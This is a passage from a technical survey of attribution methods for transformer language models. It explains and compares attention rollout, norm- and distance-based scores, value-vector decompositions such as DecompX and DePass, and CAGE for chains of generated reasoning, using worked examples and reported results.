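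The last test shows that trained attention picks out words useful for the task, but not that the original network relied on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter say the adversarial networks are a reason for caution when looking for a single faithful interpretation. Their method may not work on every task, however. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried it on question answering and inference, and it failed to produce different attention weights.

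More recent evidence from a language model also counts against reading attention weights as importance. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that forbid a particular word. In the prompts where the model was most inclined to use the word, average attention to its mention in the instruction was nearly the same when the model disobeyed (0.011) as when it obeyed (0.012). Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases.

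Some researchers still use attention weights but check them. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), for example, removes the sentences with the highest weights to see whether the legal prediction changes. Others combine each weight with its gradient. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an early removal test in which this combination ranked words better than the weight alone. Vector-based methods instead include the vectors that the weights multiply.

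### Measuring the weighted value

The output of an attention head at position *i* is a sum with one term per position:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector at position *j* after the head has mapped it back to *d* numbers. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, score each position by the length of its whole term, $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$. This can reverse the ranking:

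| Position | Attention weight | Norm of value | Norm of weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.1 | 3 | 0.30 |

Position A has nine times the weight, but B adds more than three times as much to the output.

Earlier studies had found that BERT's attention heads give very large weights to punctuation and special tokens, such as the separator between two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens have short value vectors, so they generally contribute little. For separators, the rank correlation between attention weight and value-vector length was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This fits the idea that a head puts its weight on a token that adds almost nothing when there is no useful information to collect. Common words also had shorter value vectors than rare words, but the attention weights showed no such pattern.

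The head's output is only part of what a layer produces, because the layer adds it to the vector already at that position (the residual connection). In BERT, normalisation comes after this addition, rather than before the attention part as in most recent models. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, showed that a sum of vectors $y=\sum_j y_j$ can pass through normalisation and remain a sum:

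$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)}\odot\gamma \;+\; \beta$$

Here *m* is the mean of a vector's entries, *s* is their standard deviation, $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned in training. The equation is exact only because every share is divided by the same $s(y)$, which is computed from the complete vector. The method therefore treats normalisation as fixed, as relevance propagation does, and does not credit any token for changing the divisor. It also treats the attention weights as fixed.

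With this decomposition, Kobayashi and colleagues estimated how much of each position's new vector comes from other positions. For BERT-base, the estimate is 97% using the attention weights alone and 85% using the norms of the weighted values. It falls to 22% when the residual connection is included and to 19% when normalisation is included as well, so each layer mostly preserves what was already at a position.

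Context can still have a large effect. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that the vector carried by the residual connection already contains context from earlier layers. A small amount of mixing per layer can add up to a lot over twelve layers, so a score for the whole model has to combine the mixing from all layers.

### Attention rollout

By the second layer, the position of "capital" no longer holds information about "capital" alone. If "of" then attends to that position, some of what it receives may have come from "Berlin". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace these indirect routes. It averages the attention weights over the heads in each layer, allows for the residual connection by mixing in an identity matrix *I*, and multiplies the layers together:

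$$\hat A^{l} = 0.5\,A^{l} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat A^{L}\cdots\hat A^{2}\hat A^{1}$$

Take a model with two layers and only the tokens "Berlin", "capital" and "of", in that order. Each row below shows where one position gets its information:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.8&0.2&0\\0.4&0&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat A^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.4&0.6&0\\0.2&0&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, suppose "of" has attention weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Mixing in the identity matrix turns them into 0.05, 0.4 and 0.55. Multiplying this row by $\hat A^1$ gives the scores:

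- "Berlin": 0.05 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.32
- "capital": 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24
- "of": 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44

The second layer's weights favour "capital" over "Berlin" by eight to one, but rollout puts "Berlin" ahead because half its score arrives through "capital".

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They compared rollout and raw attention with a form of leave-one-out that replaces each token with an unknown-word marker. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with leave-one-out was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout improved little on raw attention in a small BERT-type sentiment classifier, where the correlation with gradients was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

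Text generators pose a further problem because each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will then favour the first tokens unless the user corrects for this. For example, if each of three positions spreads its attention evenly over the positions available to it, then after two layers the last position has a rollout score of 0.32 for the first token and 0.24 for the second. After 32 such layers, its score for the first token is above 0.999, even though no position gave that token more attention than the others available.

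Rollout scores also don't depend on the output. For the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", rollout gives the same scores whether we ask why GPT-2 preferred "barking" to "crying" or to "walking". *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model and reported a mean average precision of 23% on a reading-comprehension dataset, compared with 74% for the paper's own perturbation method. Researchers who use rollout now tend to make more limited claims about what it shows. For example, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a summary of how attention passes information, not as an account of how the hidden vectors change.

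### GlobEnc and ALTI

Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, which the 19% figure for BERT contradicts. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) replaces the attention weights in rollout with the norms of contribution vectors, which include the actual residual connection. It also includes the normalisation after the feed-forward part, but leaves out that part's own contribution because its nonlinear function doesn't split into a sum.

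They evaluated each version on BERT classifiers by its rank correlation with gradient × input:

| What rollout multiplies | Film reviews | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, half residual | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Norms, half residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
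| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Norms and the actual residual connection account for nearly all the improvement. Adding only the first normalisation eliminates it, so accounting for more of a layer doesn't always give better scores. But gradient × input is a questionable standard because it has its own failures with saturation and normalisation, so high agreement with it doesn't establish that GlobEnc is faithful.

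Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, argued that norms are unreliable for two reasons. A long vector may point in a different direction from the layer's output, and a few entries of a hidden vector are often so large that they dominate its L2 norm. Their method, ALTI, measures how close each contribution vector $T_j$ is to the output *y* of the attention part, after the residual connection and normalisation:

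$$c_j = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_j\rVert_1\bigr)}{\sum_k \max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_k\rVert_1\bigr)}$$

The L1 norm doesn't square the entries, so very large ones have less effect than they would in a norm that does. Before rescaling, a vector equal to the output gets the highest possible score, and a vector at least as far from the output as the zero vector is gets a score of zero. ALTI then multiplies the layers' score matrices together, as rollout does with attention matrices.

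Ferrando and colleagues compared the methods by comprehensiveness (higher is better) and by sufficiency, the change in the output when only the top-scored tokens remain (lower is better). These are their results for BERT on short and long film reviews:

| Method | Short, comprehensiveness | Short, sufficiency | Long, comprehensiveness | Long, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.185 |
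| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.207 | 0.117 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.060 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.308 | 0.031 |

ALTI did best in every reported combination of model and dataset. On the short reviews, GlobEnc also did worse than gradient × input, although the two methods agreed closely.

An ablation helps separate the two objections to norms. For BERT on short reviews, replacing norms with an L2 distance to the output raised comprehensiveness from 0.134 to 0.300, and then switching to L1 raised it only to 0.317, so direction was the bigger problem there. For RoBERTa on long reviews, the two changes helped about equally, raising comprehensiveness from 0.133 to 0.203 and then to 0.266.

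All of this evidence comes from small BERT-type classifiers. *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025), a more recent use of GlobEnc, still takes its scores from BERT and uses them to shorten prompts for Llama-3. Keeping only the top-scored half of the tokens lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 0.949 to 0.921 in classification and from 0.786 to 0.146 in mathematical reasoning. BERT's scores may identify words that matter to a text's topic, but they don't explain how Llama-3 used the prompt.

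### Value Zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* avoids splitting the layer's output altogether. Its method, Value Zeroing, sets the value vectors of token *j* to zero in every head of one layer, recomputes the layer, and measures how far the output at position *i* has turned:

$$C_{ij} = 1-\cos\bigl(\tilde x_i^{\,\neg j},\ \tilde x_i\bigr)$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is the original output and $\tilde x_i^{\,\neg j}$ is the output without token *j*'s values. This is a perturbation method, but it doesn't change the queries or keys, so the attention weights stay fixed, which avoids attention self-repair within the layer. In the earlier example with two mentions of Berlin, zeroing the value of one lowers the head's output by 0.495 instead of 0.009.

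Value Zeroing also includes the feed-forward part, since the program runs it again. To score a whole prompt, the paper combines the layers by rollout. On sentences where one word determines the correct verb or pronoun, the combined scores for a fine-tuned BERT had a correlation of 0.31 with leave-one-out, compared with 0.19 for ALTI and −0.09 for GlobEnc. Even the highest correlation is low, and comparison with leave-one-out favors methods that also remove information. The single-layer scores are probably more useful. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) uses them to trace which context words shape a target word's vector at each layer.

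### What a single number leaves out

Norms, ALTI scores and cosine distances each reduce a vector to one non-negative number. Suppose the contribution vectors from four tokens sum to a position's final vector, (2, 0). Two candidate words have the unembedding rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their logits are the final vector's first and second entries, 2 and 0.

| Token | Contribution vector | L2 norm | ALTI score | Share of first word's logit | Share of second word's logit |
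|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 5) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B | (0, −5) | 5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| C | (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| D | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Norms rank A and B as the most important tokens, although the two cancel completely and contribute nothing to the first word's logit. ALTI gives both a score of zero, which fits their joint effect but obscures the fact that the second word's logit would fall by 5 without A's contribution. D lowers the first word's logit, yet ALTI gives it the same score as a token with no effect, and its norm could be mistaken for modest support. Neither method can show that A supports the second word and B opposes it.

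Rollout loses more information at every layer. In the three-token example, it credits "Berlin" with 40% of whatever "of" takes from the position of "capital". But that position holds a mixture, and the second layer's value matrix might pass on the part that came from "capital" and discard the part that came from "Berlin". Rollout can't detect this because it has replaced the vectors with the number 0.4. To avoid this problem, *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) keeps each token's vector separate all the way to the output.

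## Following each token's contribution through to the output

Like all vector-based methods, DecompX writes the hidden vector at position *i* after layer *l* as a sum of contribution vectors $x_{i\Leftarrow k}^{l}$, one for each input token *k*. It passes these vectors through every layer alongside the ordinary computation and converts them to numbers only at the output.

### From embeddings to shares of a logit

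Before the first layer, each position holds only its own token's embedding. In the Berlin prompt, the position of "of" therefore starts with one contribution vector equal to the embedding of "of" and eight vectors of zeros. Every later step must update the nine vectors so that they still sum to the model's actual vector at that position.

In attention, each head *h* multiplies the vector at every position by a matrix $W_h$ and adds up the results using its attention weights $\alpha_{ij}^h$. Once we freeze the weights, both operations are linear, so we can apply them to each token's contribution separately:

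$$a_{i\Leftarrow k} = \sum_h\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{h}\,W_h\,x_{j\Leftarrow k}$$

The residual connection adds the old vector to the attention output, so the new contribution of token *k* is $x_{i\Leftarrow k}+a_{i\Leftarrow k}$. Normalisation also applies to each contribution separately if its divisor is frozen.

The feed-forward part begins and ends with a matrix multiplication, which again applies to each contribution separately. In between, each neuron receives a number *z*, the sum of one part $z_k$ per token, and outputs $f(z)$. Because *f* is nonlinear, $f(z)$ is generally not the sum of the $f(z_k)$, so the method needs a rule for dividing the neuron's output among the tokens. The exact methods in this family differ mainly in which rule they use.

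After the last layer and the final normalisation, the token's share of the logit of word *c* is the dot product of its contribution vector with that word's row $u_c$ of the unembedding matrix:

$$s_k = u_c\cdot x_{i\Leftarrow k}^{L}$$

The shares are signed and add up to the logit, except for any constants the method leaves out. For a contrastive explanation, we subtract the foil's shares from the target's.

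Keeping each token's contribution as a separate vector solves rollout's problem with the mixture at "capital". Suppose the vector there is (4, 3), with (4, 0) from "Berlin" and (0, 3) from "capital". A head at "of" attends to this position with weight 0.8, and its matrix keeps only the second number. The position "of" then receives (0, 2.4), and the decomposition correctly credits all of it to "capital".

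### DecompX

Modarressi and colleagues designed DecompX for BERT-type classifiers. To divide a neuron's output, it replaces the activation function with a straight line through the origin and the neuron's actual operating point. The slope of that line is $f(z)/z$, so each token gets

$$\frac{f(z)}{z}\,z_k$$

Relevance propagation uses the same ratio in its backward pass. With all these quantities frozen, only a chain of matrices connects an embedding to a logit, and multiplying the chain from either end gives the same result. If we ignore constants, DecompX therefore gives the same scores as a backward pass that freezes the same quantities. The backward pass takes much less compute but explains only one output, while the contribution vectors give shares for every possible output and break down the hidden vector at every layer and position.

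Many layers in BERT also add a constant vector, or bias, that belongs to no token. DecompX divides each bias *b* among the tokens in proportion to the absolute value of its dot product with their contributions:

$$\omega_k = \frac{|b\cdot x_{i\Leftarrow k}|}{\sum_m |b\cdot x_{i\Leftarrow m}|}$$

If two tokens' dot products are 3 and −1, the first token gets three quarters of the bias and the second gets one quarter. Modarressi and colleagues chose this rule after preliminary tests, but any other set of weights that add up to 1 would also preserve the total.

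The DecompX experiments used BERT models fine-tuned for film reviews (SST-2), natural language inference (MNLI), question answering (QNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain). They masked the highest-scored tokens and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability over several masking levels, so higher numbers are better. The last three rows of the table are ablations.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
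|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward layers | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| DecompX without feed-forward layers | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
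| DecompX without the classifier's output layers | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

DecompX scored best on every dataset, usually by a wide margin, although integrated gradients was run with ten steps, which is very few. DecompX also did well when only the top-scored tokens were kept. When each SST-2 review was cut to its highest-scored 10% of tokens, the model's accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points from 92.9% with DecompX, compared with 7.3 points for the next best vector-based method and 15.6 for the best gradient-based one.

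In the ablations, the output layers contributed more to the improvement than any other component. Without them, the method has to score each token by the length of its final vector, and on SST-2 it then did worse than every baseline. Leaving out biases hardly affected the results, though Modarressi and colleagues found that it could obscure whether a token's effect was positive or negative.

This version differs from GlobEnc with feed-forward layers mainly in keeping the vectors between layers instead of reducing them to numbers. Keeping the vectors helped on three datasets but hurt on SST-2 (0.288 against 0.326). So for the film reviews in SST-2, at least, the benefit came from measuring each vector's effect on the output, which keeping the vectors makes possible.

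### Tangent lines and ALTI-Logit for text generators

Modarressi and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test models such as GPT-2. In the same year, *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) introduced a similar decomposition for models that predict the next word. It keeps all the biases in a separate vector instead of dividing them among the tokens. It also replaces the activation function with its tangent line, whose slope is the ordinary derivative, and adds the tangent's intercept to the bias vector.

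The two rules agree for ReLU but not for smoother functions. SiLU, a smooth function common in recent models, turns an input of 2 into 1.76. If the input consists of 3 from one token and −1 from another, DecompX assigns them 2.64 and −0.88. The tangent rule assigns them 3.27 and −1.09 and adds the remaining −0.42 to the bias vector. Both sets add up to 1.76.

To score a token, Oh and Schuler subtract its share from each logit, apply softmax again, and measure how much the log-probability of the next word falls. Unlike the gradient of the log-probability, this score doesn't approach zero whenever the model is confident. The attention weights and everything else upstream of the logits remain as they were with the token present, so the score also differs from leave-one-out.

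Oh and Schuler applied the method to OPT-125M, a small model from 2022, and examined the highest-scoring context word for each of 162,882 predicted words. The best predictor of a high score was how strongly the two words tend to occur together, as "wedding" and "groom" do. A grammatical link between the words was the next best predictor, and whether they referred to the same person or thing added little. For personal pronouns, the highest-scoring word was part of an earlier mention of the same entity in only 27% of cases, compared with 37% for the most recent word with the same part of speech. At least in a small model, a prediction like "Germany" could well depend mostly on a familiar word pair.

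*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) presents a shortcut called ALTI-Logit. In each layer, the method calculates how much the vector at each position adds to the predicted word's logit through attention at the final position. It then divides that amount among the input tokens, using ALTI's estimate of how much of the vector comes from each token. Suppose the vectors at two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit, and one token makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second. The token's score is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

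ALTI-Logit therefore measures effects on the output, but it represents the mixing in earlier layers with single numbers, as rollout does. It also doesn't divide the feed-forward layers' logit contributions among the tokens, so the token scores don't add up to the logit. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* nevertheless groups ALTI-Logit with relevance propagation, because both start from the predicted logit and redistribute it.

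Ferrando and colleagues tested contrastive scores on GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly using the grammatical evidence that Yin and Neubig defined. ALTI-Logit ranked this evidence higher than gradient norms, gradient × input and erasure did. A simpler version that ignores mixing did about as well overall, but ALTI-Logit was better when the evidence was far from the predicted word. The test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Ferrando and colleagues recommend ALTI-Logit only as a debugging tool, in combination with other methods.

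### DePass

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, apply the full decomposition to much larger text generators and change the rule for neurons. DePass divides a neuron's output by a softmax over the tokens' parts of its input:

$$\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}\,f(z)$$

If a ReLU neuron receives +3 from one token and −1 from another, its output is 2. The slope rule credits the tokens with 3 and −1. The softmax weights are 0.982 and 0.018, so DePass credits the tokens with about 1.96 and 0.04. The second token's share is positive even though it reduced the neuron's output, because softmax weights can't be negative. A token can still get a negative share of the logit, since the neuron may lower that logit.

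The softmax rule also gives credit to tokens that had no effect on the neuron. If one token in a nine-token prompt supplies +3 and the other eight supply 0, the first gets only 72% of the output. In a 2,000-token prompt, it would get 1%. Merging tokens also changes the total. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the two pieces of "Catalonia" score 6.16 and 1.27, which add up to 7.43, but the word scores 6.38 when DePass treats it as a single unit from the start. With the slope rule, ignoring biases, the two figures would always be equal.

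One of their examples is the Berlin prompt. For the logit of "Germany", "capital" scores 5.27 and "Berlin" 3.48, while "artist" scores only 1.14 and "The" 1.03. Oddly, "The" scores nearly as much as "artist", perhaps partly because the softmax rule spreads credit so widely.

The high score for "capital" doesn't necessarily explain why the model chose Germany over another country. Hong and colleagues' scores for the prompt "The capital of France is" illustrate the problem. They explain two possible continuations, "Paris" and "known", and subtracting one set of shares from the other gives a contrastive explanation:

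| Token | Share of "Paris" logit | Share of "known" logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text marker | −0.30 | 0.09 | −0.39 |
| "The" | 1.20 | 1.91 | −0.71 |
| "capital" | 8.94 | 6.00 | 2.94 |
| "of" | 1.02 | 1.41 | −0.39 |
| "France" | 5.06 | 1.80 | 3.26 |
| "is" | 1.20 | 1.41 | −0.21 |

"capital" has the largest share of both logits, but "France" contributes slightly more to the preference for "Paris".

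Hong and colleagues tested DePass on prompts that ask for a fact, such as "Audible.com is owned by", and prompts that test indirect objects, such as "Tom and Amy went to the store. Tom handed a bag to", where the model should answer "Amy". With LLaMA 2 13B, masking DePass's top-scored tokens reduced the probability of the correct answer more than masking those chosen by gradient × input, integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP or three attention-based methods. When only the top-scored tokens were kept, all the methods performed about equally well, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead.

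Hong and colleagues also compared the softmax rule with a linear rule for dividing each neuron's output, similar to the slope rule. For LLaMA 2 7B on the factual prompts, removing the top 10% of tokens changed the probability of the correct answer by 81% with the softmax rule and 59% with the linear one. They acknowledge that the softmax rule is a heuristic, so these results are the main argument for it.

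A later comparison is less favourable. Jantsch and colleagues tested DePass on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by replacing token embeddings with zeros. Their overall score is the correct answer's average probability with only the top-scored tokens kept, minus its average with those tokens removed:

| Method | Factual prompts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
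| Average attention weights | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation (Jantsch and colleagues) | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

DePass performed about as well as integrated gradients on the first two tasks, but much worse than random on film reviews. The softmax rule tends to spread credit across long prompts, which could be one reason for the poor result, but DePass did reasonably well on the reading-comprehension prompts, which also contain whole paragraphs.

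### An exact sum is not enough

Hong and colleagues present the exact sum as a guarantee of faithfulness, but it does not determine the individual scores. The slope, tangent and softmax rules all satisfy it and still give different scores. Completeness has the same limitation for integrated gradients.

An exact sum can also hide an influence completely. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives +1 from one token and −3 from another. Its total input is −2, so its output is 0 and the slope is 0. The slope rule credits both tokens with 0, and these shares add up correctly. Yet if we remove the second token, the output rises to 1. The table compares this neuron with the earlier one, which received +3 and −1:

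| Method | +3 | −1 | +1 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope rule | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax rule | 1.96 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The slope rule overstates the effect of removing the +3 token but correctly predicts the effect of removing the −1 token. The softmax rule is nearly right for the +3 token but gives the wrong sign for the −1 token. For the inactive neuron, neither rule shows that the −3 token is lowering the output. SHAP does, because it also runs the neuron with each token alone.

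This failure matters most when a word works by suppressing something. If "not" in an instruction keeps certain neurons inactive, the decomposition leaves that effect out of the word's contribution, even though deleting the word could change the answer.

The comparison by Jantsch and colleagues suggests that scores don't need to add up exactly to give good results either. On 200 of the factual prompts, the sum of their method's scores missed the target logit by about 73% on average. DePass's shares add up exactly, but its scores did worse than theirs on all three tasks.

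Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, question exact decompositions on different grounds. They trained translation models and used Oh and Schuler's tangent rule to split each hidden vector into parts from the source sentence, the translation so far and the biases. They measured each part's relative length and its angle to the whole vector. Changes in these measurements often correlated well with changes in translation quality across a test set, but the correlations were often much lower for individual sentences.

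Three of the models were trained on the same Russian–English data and differed only in their random starting points. In a statistical test, their measurements were no more alike than those of models trained on different sets of languages. Mickus and Vázquez conclude that the decomposition reflects the individual model more than the sentence. This is a good reason not to generalise from one model to another, but it is weaker evidence against the token scores themselves, because the study measured lengths and angles instead of shares of a logit. Two models with different weights may also really compute their answers differently.

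### What frozen attention hides

As in relevance propagation, freezing the attention weights hides a token's effect on those weights. In the prompt about Tom and Amy, the second "Tom" matters because it shows that the bag must go to someone else. Suppose a head at the last position can copy either name, and would add 10 to the logit of "Amy" if all its attention were on "Amy". The second "Tom" raises the attention weight on "Amy" from 0.5 to 0.9, so the head adds 9 instead of 5. With attention frozen, the method credits all 9 to "Amy" and nothing to the second "Tom", although 4 of the 9 depend on it.

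DePass therefore traces what information moved between positions, but not why the heads moved it, which Hong and colleagues describe as an open problem. The query and the key are each a sum over the input tokens, so for every head and every pair of positions, their product has up to 81 terms for the Berlin prompt and up to four million for a 2,000-token prompt. Most of these terms involve two different tokens, so we would need another rule to divide each term between them.

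Jantsch and colleagues avoid the explosion by working backward from the logit and giving up exactness. They pass half of each head's credit through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys, and use AttnLRP's approximation for softmax. In gated feed-forward layers, they divide the credit equally between the gate and the branch it multiplies. When they varied these splits on factual prompts, the token scores were best with 50% to 70% of the credit on the values and the gated branch. Ignoring the queries, keys and gates, as pure value-tracing does, made the scores worse. This supports tracing how tokens affect attention, although the experiment varied the attention and gate splits together.

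### Memory and running time

An ordinary forward pass stores one vector per position, but the decomposition stores one per position for every input token. With 2,000 tokens and 4,096 two-byte numbers per vector, a single layer's hidden vectors take about 16 megabytes, while its full set of contribution vectors takes about 33 gigabytes. Roughly half of the contribution vectors are zero, because no position can draw on later tokens, but doubling the prompt length still quadruples the memory. Hong and colleagues process the contributions in groups to use less memory, which takes longer.

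In tests by Jantsch and colleagues, DePass took 15 seconds on the factual prompts and their backward method took 5. On reading comprehension, where the prompts are longer, DePass took 5,452 seconds and the backward method took 129. A backward pass is therefore more practical for a single prediction from a long prompt. A full decomposition is more useful for short prompts, for comparing many possible outputs, or for seeing how a hidden vector builds up from layer to layer.

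## Explaining a token that depends on earlier generated tokens

The methods described so far explain one prediction from all the text before it. In the Berlin prompt, the user wrote all of that text. But current language models often generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so most of the text before the answer comes from the model.

Suppose the prompt is "Anna has 3 apples, buys 4 more and gives away 2. How many are left?" The model writes "3 + 4 = 7, and 7 − 2 =" and then predicts "5". It can get "5" from "7 − 2" alone. If we delete "4" from the prompt but keep what the model wrote, it will probably still predict "5", so leave-one-out gives "4" a score near zero. That score is correct when the written reasoning is held fixed. But most users want to know which parts of the prompt led to the answer, and "4" mattered because it led the model to write "7".

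*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a single example in which Qwen3-8B had to follow a chain of variable assignments. The reasoning tokens received about 80% of the answer's attribution, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer. The highest-scoring tenth of the prompt tokens included 26% of the relevant ones when the model answered directly, but fewer than 10% when it reasoned first.

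### Scoring each generated token and summing

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, describe the usual practice, which they call row attribution. A program scores each generated token of interest against the text before it, discards the scores on other generated tokens, and adds up the rest:

$$a_k = \sum_{t\in O} s_{t,k}$$

*O* is the set of generated tokens to explain, and $s_{t,k}$ is the score of prompt token *k* for generated token *t*. If *O* contains only the answer, the sum includes only the prompt tokens' direct scores for the answer. If *O* contains the whole response, the sum also includes the contribution of "4" to "7", but it weights every generated token equally, including those in remarks that didn't affect the answer.

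In a small example, the prompt has two tokens, A and B, and the model generates two more:

| Scores for | A | B | First generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generated token | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Second generated token | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The second token's direct scores for A and B are both 0.1, although it depends mostly on the first token, which came almost entirely from A. Summing the scores over both generated tokens gives a reasonable-looking 1.0 for A and 0.2 for B, but a sum also counts generated text that the second token doesn't use. If the model had also written an irrelevant remark that scores 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B, both sums would be 1.1, and A and B would be tied again.

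### CAGE

Walker and Ewetz's method, Context Attribution via Graph Explanations (CAGE), keeps the scores that row attribution discards. It works with any base method that can score a generated token against everything before it. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides each generated token's scores by their total, so that they add up to 1. The result is a token influence graph, in which each arrow runs from an earlier token to a later one. (Walker and Ewetz call it an attribution graph, a name that other researchers use for graphs of a model's internal features.)

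CAGE explains a token by multiplying the scores along each path from the prompt to that token, then adding the products. In the example, A contributes 0.1 to the second token directly and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 through the first token, for a total of 0.82. B contributes 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. The irrelevant remark changes nothing because no path leads from it to the second token.

For longer texts, let *G* be the matrix that holds one row of scores per token, with rows of zeros for the prompt. The total influence is

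$$Y = G + G^2 + G^3 + \cdots = G(I-G)^{-1}$$

where $G^2$ covers paths through one intermediate token, $G^3$ covers paths through two, and so on. The sum is finite because no token can influence an earlier one. We can also think of it as a random walk that starts at the token we want to explain and jumps to earlier tokens with probabilities equal to their scores. A's score of 0.82 is the probability that the walk reaches the prompt at A. Attention rollout does a similar calculation, but across layers instead of generated tokens.

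Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They scored whole sentences rather than tokens to save compute. In one dataset, the model had to give three claims from a list of nine. Another contained arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added, and the third, MorehopQA, required several steps of reasoning about a passage.

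The table averages their results on the arithmetic problems over the four models. Coverage is the fraction of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit, so higher is better. The removal test masks the top-scored sentences first and measures how probable the original output remains, so lower is better.

| Base method | Coverage, summed | Coverage, CAGE | Removal, summed | Removal, CAGE |
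|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Context length probing | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| ReAGent (replaces text with plausible alternatives) | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Masking one sentence at a time | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and base method, by 40% on average and up to 134%. It also did better in every removal test on all three datasets, with average gains of 11% to 16% and a maximum of 37%. But the large gains came mainly from the last two methods in the table, and integrated gradients improved only slightly.

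### What the path sum assumes

CAGE treats influence as flowing through the text in fixed proportions. Suppose the model writes "Ada Lovelace was born in 1815", taking the name from one part of the prompt and the year from another, and then uses only the year in its answer. At the sentence level, the path sum still credits the part of the prompt that supplied the name.

Making each row sum to 1 also discards how strongly a token depended on the text before it. Raw scores of 9 and 1 become 0.9 and 0.1, and so do raw scores of 0.09 and 0.01. If the model recalls a fact from its training while it reasons, the row has no entry for that source, so earlier tokens get all the credit.

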